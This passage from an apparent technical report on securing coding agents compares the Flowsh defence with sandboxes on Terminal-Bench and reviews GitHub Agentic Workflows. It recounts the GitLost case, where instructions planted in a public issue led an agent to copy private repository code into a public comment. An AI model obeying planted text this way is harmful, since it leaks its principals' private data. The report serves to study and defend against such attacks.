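The team compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using GPT-6.2 Sol. An idealised approver granted every harmless request and refused every malicious one. The team tested attacks on a separate set of office and issue-sorting tasks with no approver, and assumed that any planted text the model read gave the attacker full control of the model.

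| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, with common sites allowed and key settings files protected | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and access only to package registries | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
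| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

With the approver, Flowsh completed slightly more tasks than the standard sandbox and made far fewer requests. The standard sandbox's three failures all came from one attack, which wrote an editor task file that the sandbox didn't protect. Pillar found the same kind of gap in commercial products.

Flowsh would probably do worse in practice than on Terminal-Bench, because the team labelled the benchmark's files as trusted and public. A developer's private code or a stranger's repository would trigger more checks. The team also labelled package registries as trusted, although anyone can publish a package on the main ones. Real approvers aren't ideal either, as Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers showed. People might read requests more carefully if they saw only one for every two or three tasks, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested that.

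*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists runtime overhead as a weakness of earlier tracking systems. Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per simple shell call, versus under 0.1 seconds for the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer, which is tolerable for most work. A more annoying limitation is that Flowsh stops every program when the command that started it ends, so an agent can't leave a test server running. This caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with the approver.

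### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built several of these ideas into Agentic Workflows, a product in public preview since June 2026. Maintainers describe a job in plain language, and a coding agent does it inside GitHub Actions. GitHub (2026) suggests using Agentic Workflows to sort issues, investigate failed builds and update documentation.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall and holds no secrets. A proxy outside the container adds the model's API key to requests, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. An agent set up this way shouldn't be able to leak the API keys that Guan stole in Comment and Control, because they wouldn't be in its container.

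The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. It proposes changes, and ordinary software checks them after the agent finishes. Maintainers decide which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that looks for injection attempts and malicious code before any change takes effect.

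GitHub acknowledges a trade-off in keeping secrets from the agent, because coding work needs compilers, scripts and much of the machine's other software. It gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected folders. The list of hidden folders is another blocklist, though a fresh pipeline machine should have much less to hide than a developer's laptop.

Maintainers can also limit what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels of trust based on who wrote something and whether a maintainer has accepted it. At the "merged" level, the agent sees only code and pull requests that are already part of the project. At the "approved" level, it also sees text from the project's owners, members and collaborators. A maintainer can easily let a stranger's issue through by adding a label or an emoji reaction,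 but may be approving a hidden comment along with the visible text.

### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that an agent in this system could still leak private code. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attacker needed only to post one issue in a public repository. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the workflow read each newly assigned issue and replied with a comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Instructions in the issue made the agent copy private content into its public comment.

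The workflow had all three properties in the Rule of Two: it read a stranger's text, had access to private data, and could publish a comment. Keeping credentials away from the agent didn't help, because the attacker wanted the private code itself. The workflow was allowed to post comments, and a check for leaked passwords wouldn't stop an ordinary paragraph from a private file.

The design gave the workflow far too much read access and didn't check whether data from a private source was going into a public comment. GitHub Next acknowledges that its system labels data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop that data from reaching a public page.

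Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the configuration, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a flaw in the product. Both explanations have merit. Maintainers could limit such a workflow to one repository, which would have prevented this leak and left an agent that answers questions about one project almost as useful. But a product built on the assumption that agents will misbehave shouldn't let one post text from a private repository on a public page without at least a warning.

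GitHub Next plans to enforce the privacy labels it already records, which would be a code fix for the GitLost leak. Some legitimate jobs would then need an exception, such as one that writes public release notes from private development work. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's claim that the flaw has no code fix, which is true of the model's tendency to follow planted text but not of the leak. Cross found no CVE for GitLost and no reports of real attacks.

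### Measures available now

Most teams won't build their own version of CaMeL or Flowsh, but they can get part of the benefit from measures that existing tools support.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Misuse while the token still works | Set-up for each service, and renewal during long tasks |
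| A clean checkout for each run | Files or settings left by one run from affecting the next | Hostile text in the project itself or in a new issue | Repeated downloads and builds |
| Read-only runs | Changes to code, settings and releases | Theft through any comment, log or web request | A person or another job must apply the results |
| Network allowlists | Sending data to unlisted servers | Uploads to an attacker's account on an allowed service | Failed installs and lookups, and a list to maintain |
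| Disposable machines | Lasting damage to the developer's computer, and theft of files kept off the machine | Theft of anything copied onto the machine, and flaws in code the developer later accepts | Start-up time, and no easy access to local files and services |

Short-lived credentials would have helped Cline, where a stolen token still worked days after the company tried to replace it. But they don't limit what an agent does with a token while it still works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. The token's permissions also have to be narrow, and GitLost shows that this applies to read access as well as write access.

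A clean checkout would have prevented the attack on OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow, in which one run left an instruction file for the next. The checkout also has to exclude shared caches.

A disposable machine with a fresh checkout and no credentials is probably the best tradeoff for working on a stranger's repository. The developer can let the agent install packages and run tests without supervision, but still has to review any code before using it elsewhere.

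From 2 December 2026, GitHub blocks the `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories. This trigger can give a build job the project's secrets when a stranger submits a pull request. The change doesn't affect agents that start when someone opens an issue.

### Tasks that need everything at once

These measures work best when a developer can do without one of the agent's capabilities. A general coding agent must often read untrusted code, run it and reach the network in the same task. If the developer's own code is private, the agent has all three properties in the Rule of Two.

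Suppose a company asks an agent to update a third-party package in its private product. The agent has to read the package's notes, install the new version, run the product's tests, and look up any errors. The package's authors could have planted instructions in the notes or hostile code in the package. The company's source code has to be on the machine because the agent has to edit it.

In the office and issue-sorting tasks, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks that didn't mix untrusted and confidential data, with or without an approver. For tasks that did mix them, it completed 21 of 27 runs with the ideal approver and only 6 of 27 without one.

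The company could split the update into stages. An agent with internet access but no private code would collect the package and its documentation, and an offline agent would then install it and run the tests. Codex's cloud version separates setup from the agent's work in a similar way. But if a test fails because another package is missing, the offline agent has to stop until someone fetches the package, restarts from the first stage, or lets an agent that has read both the private code and the untrusted text go back online.
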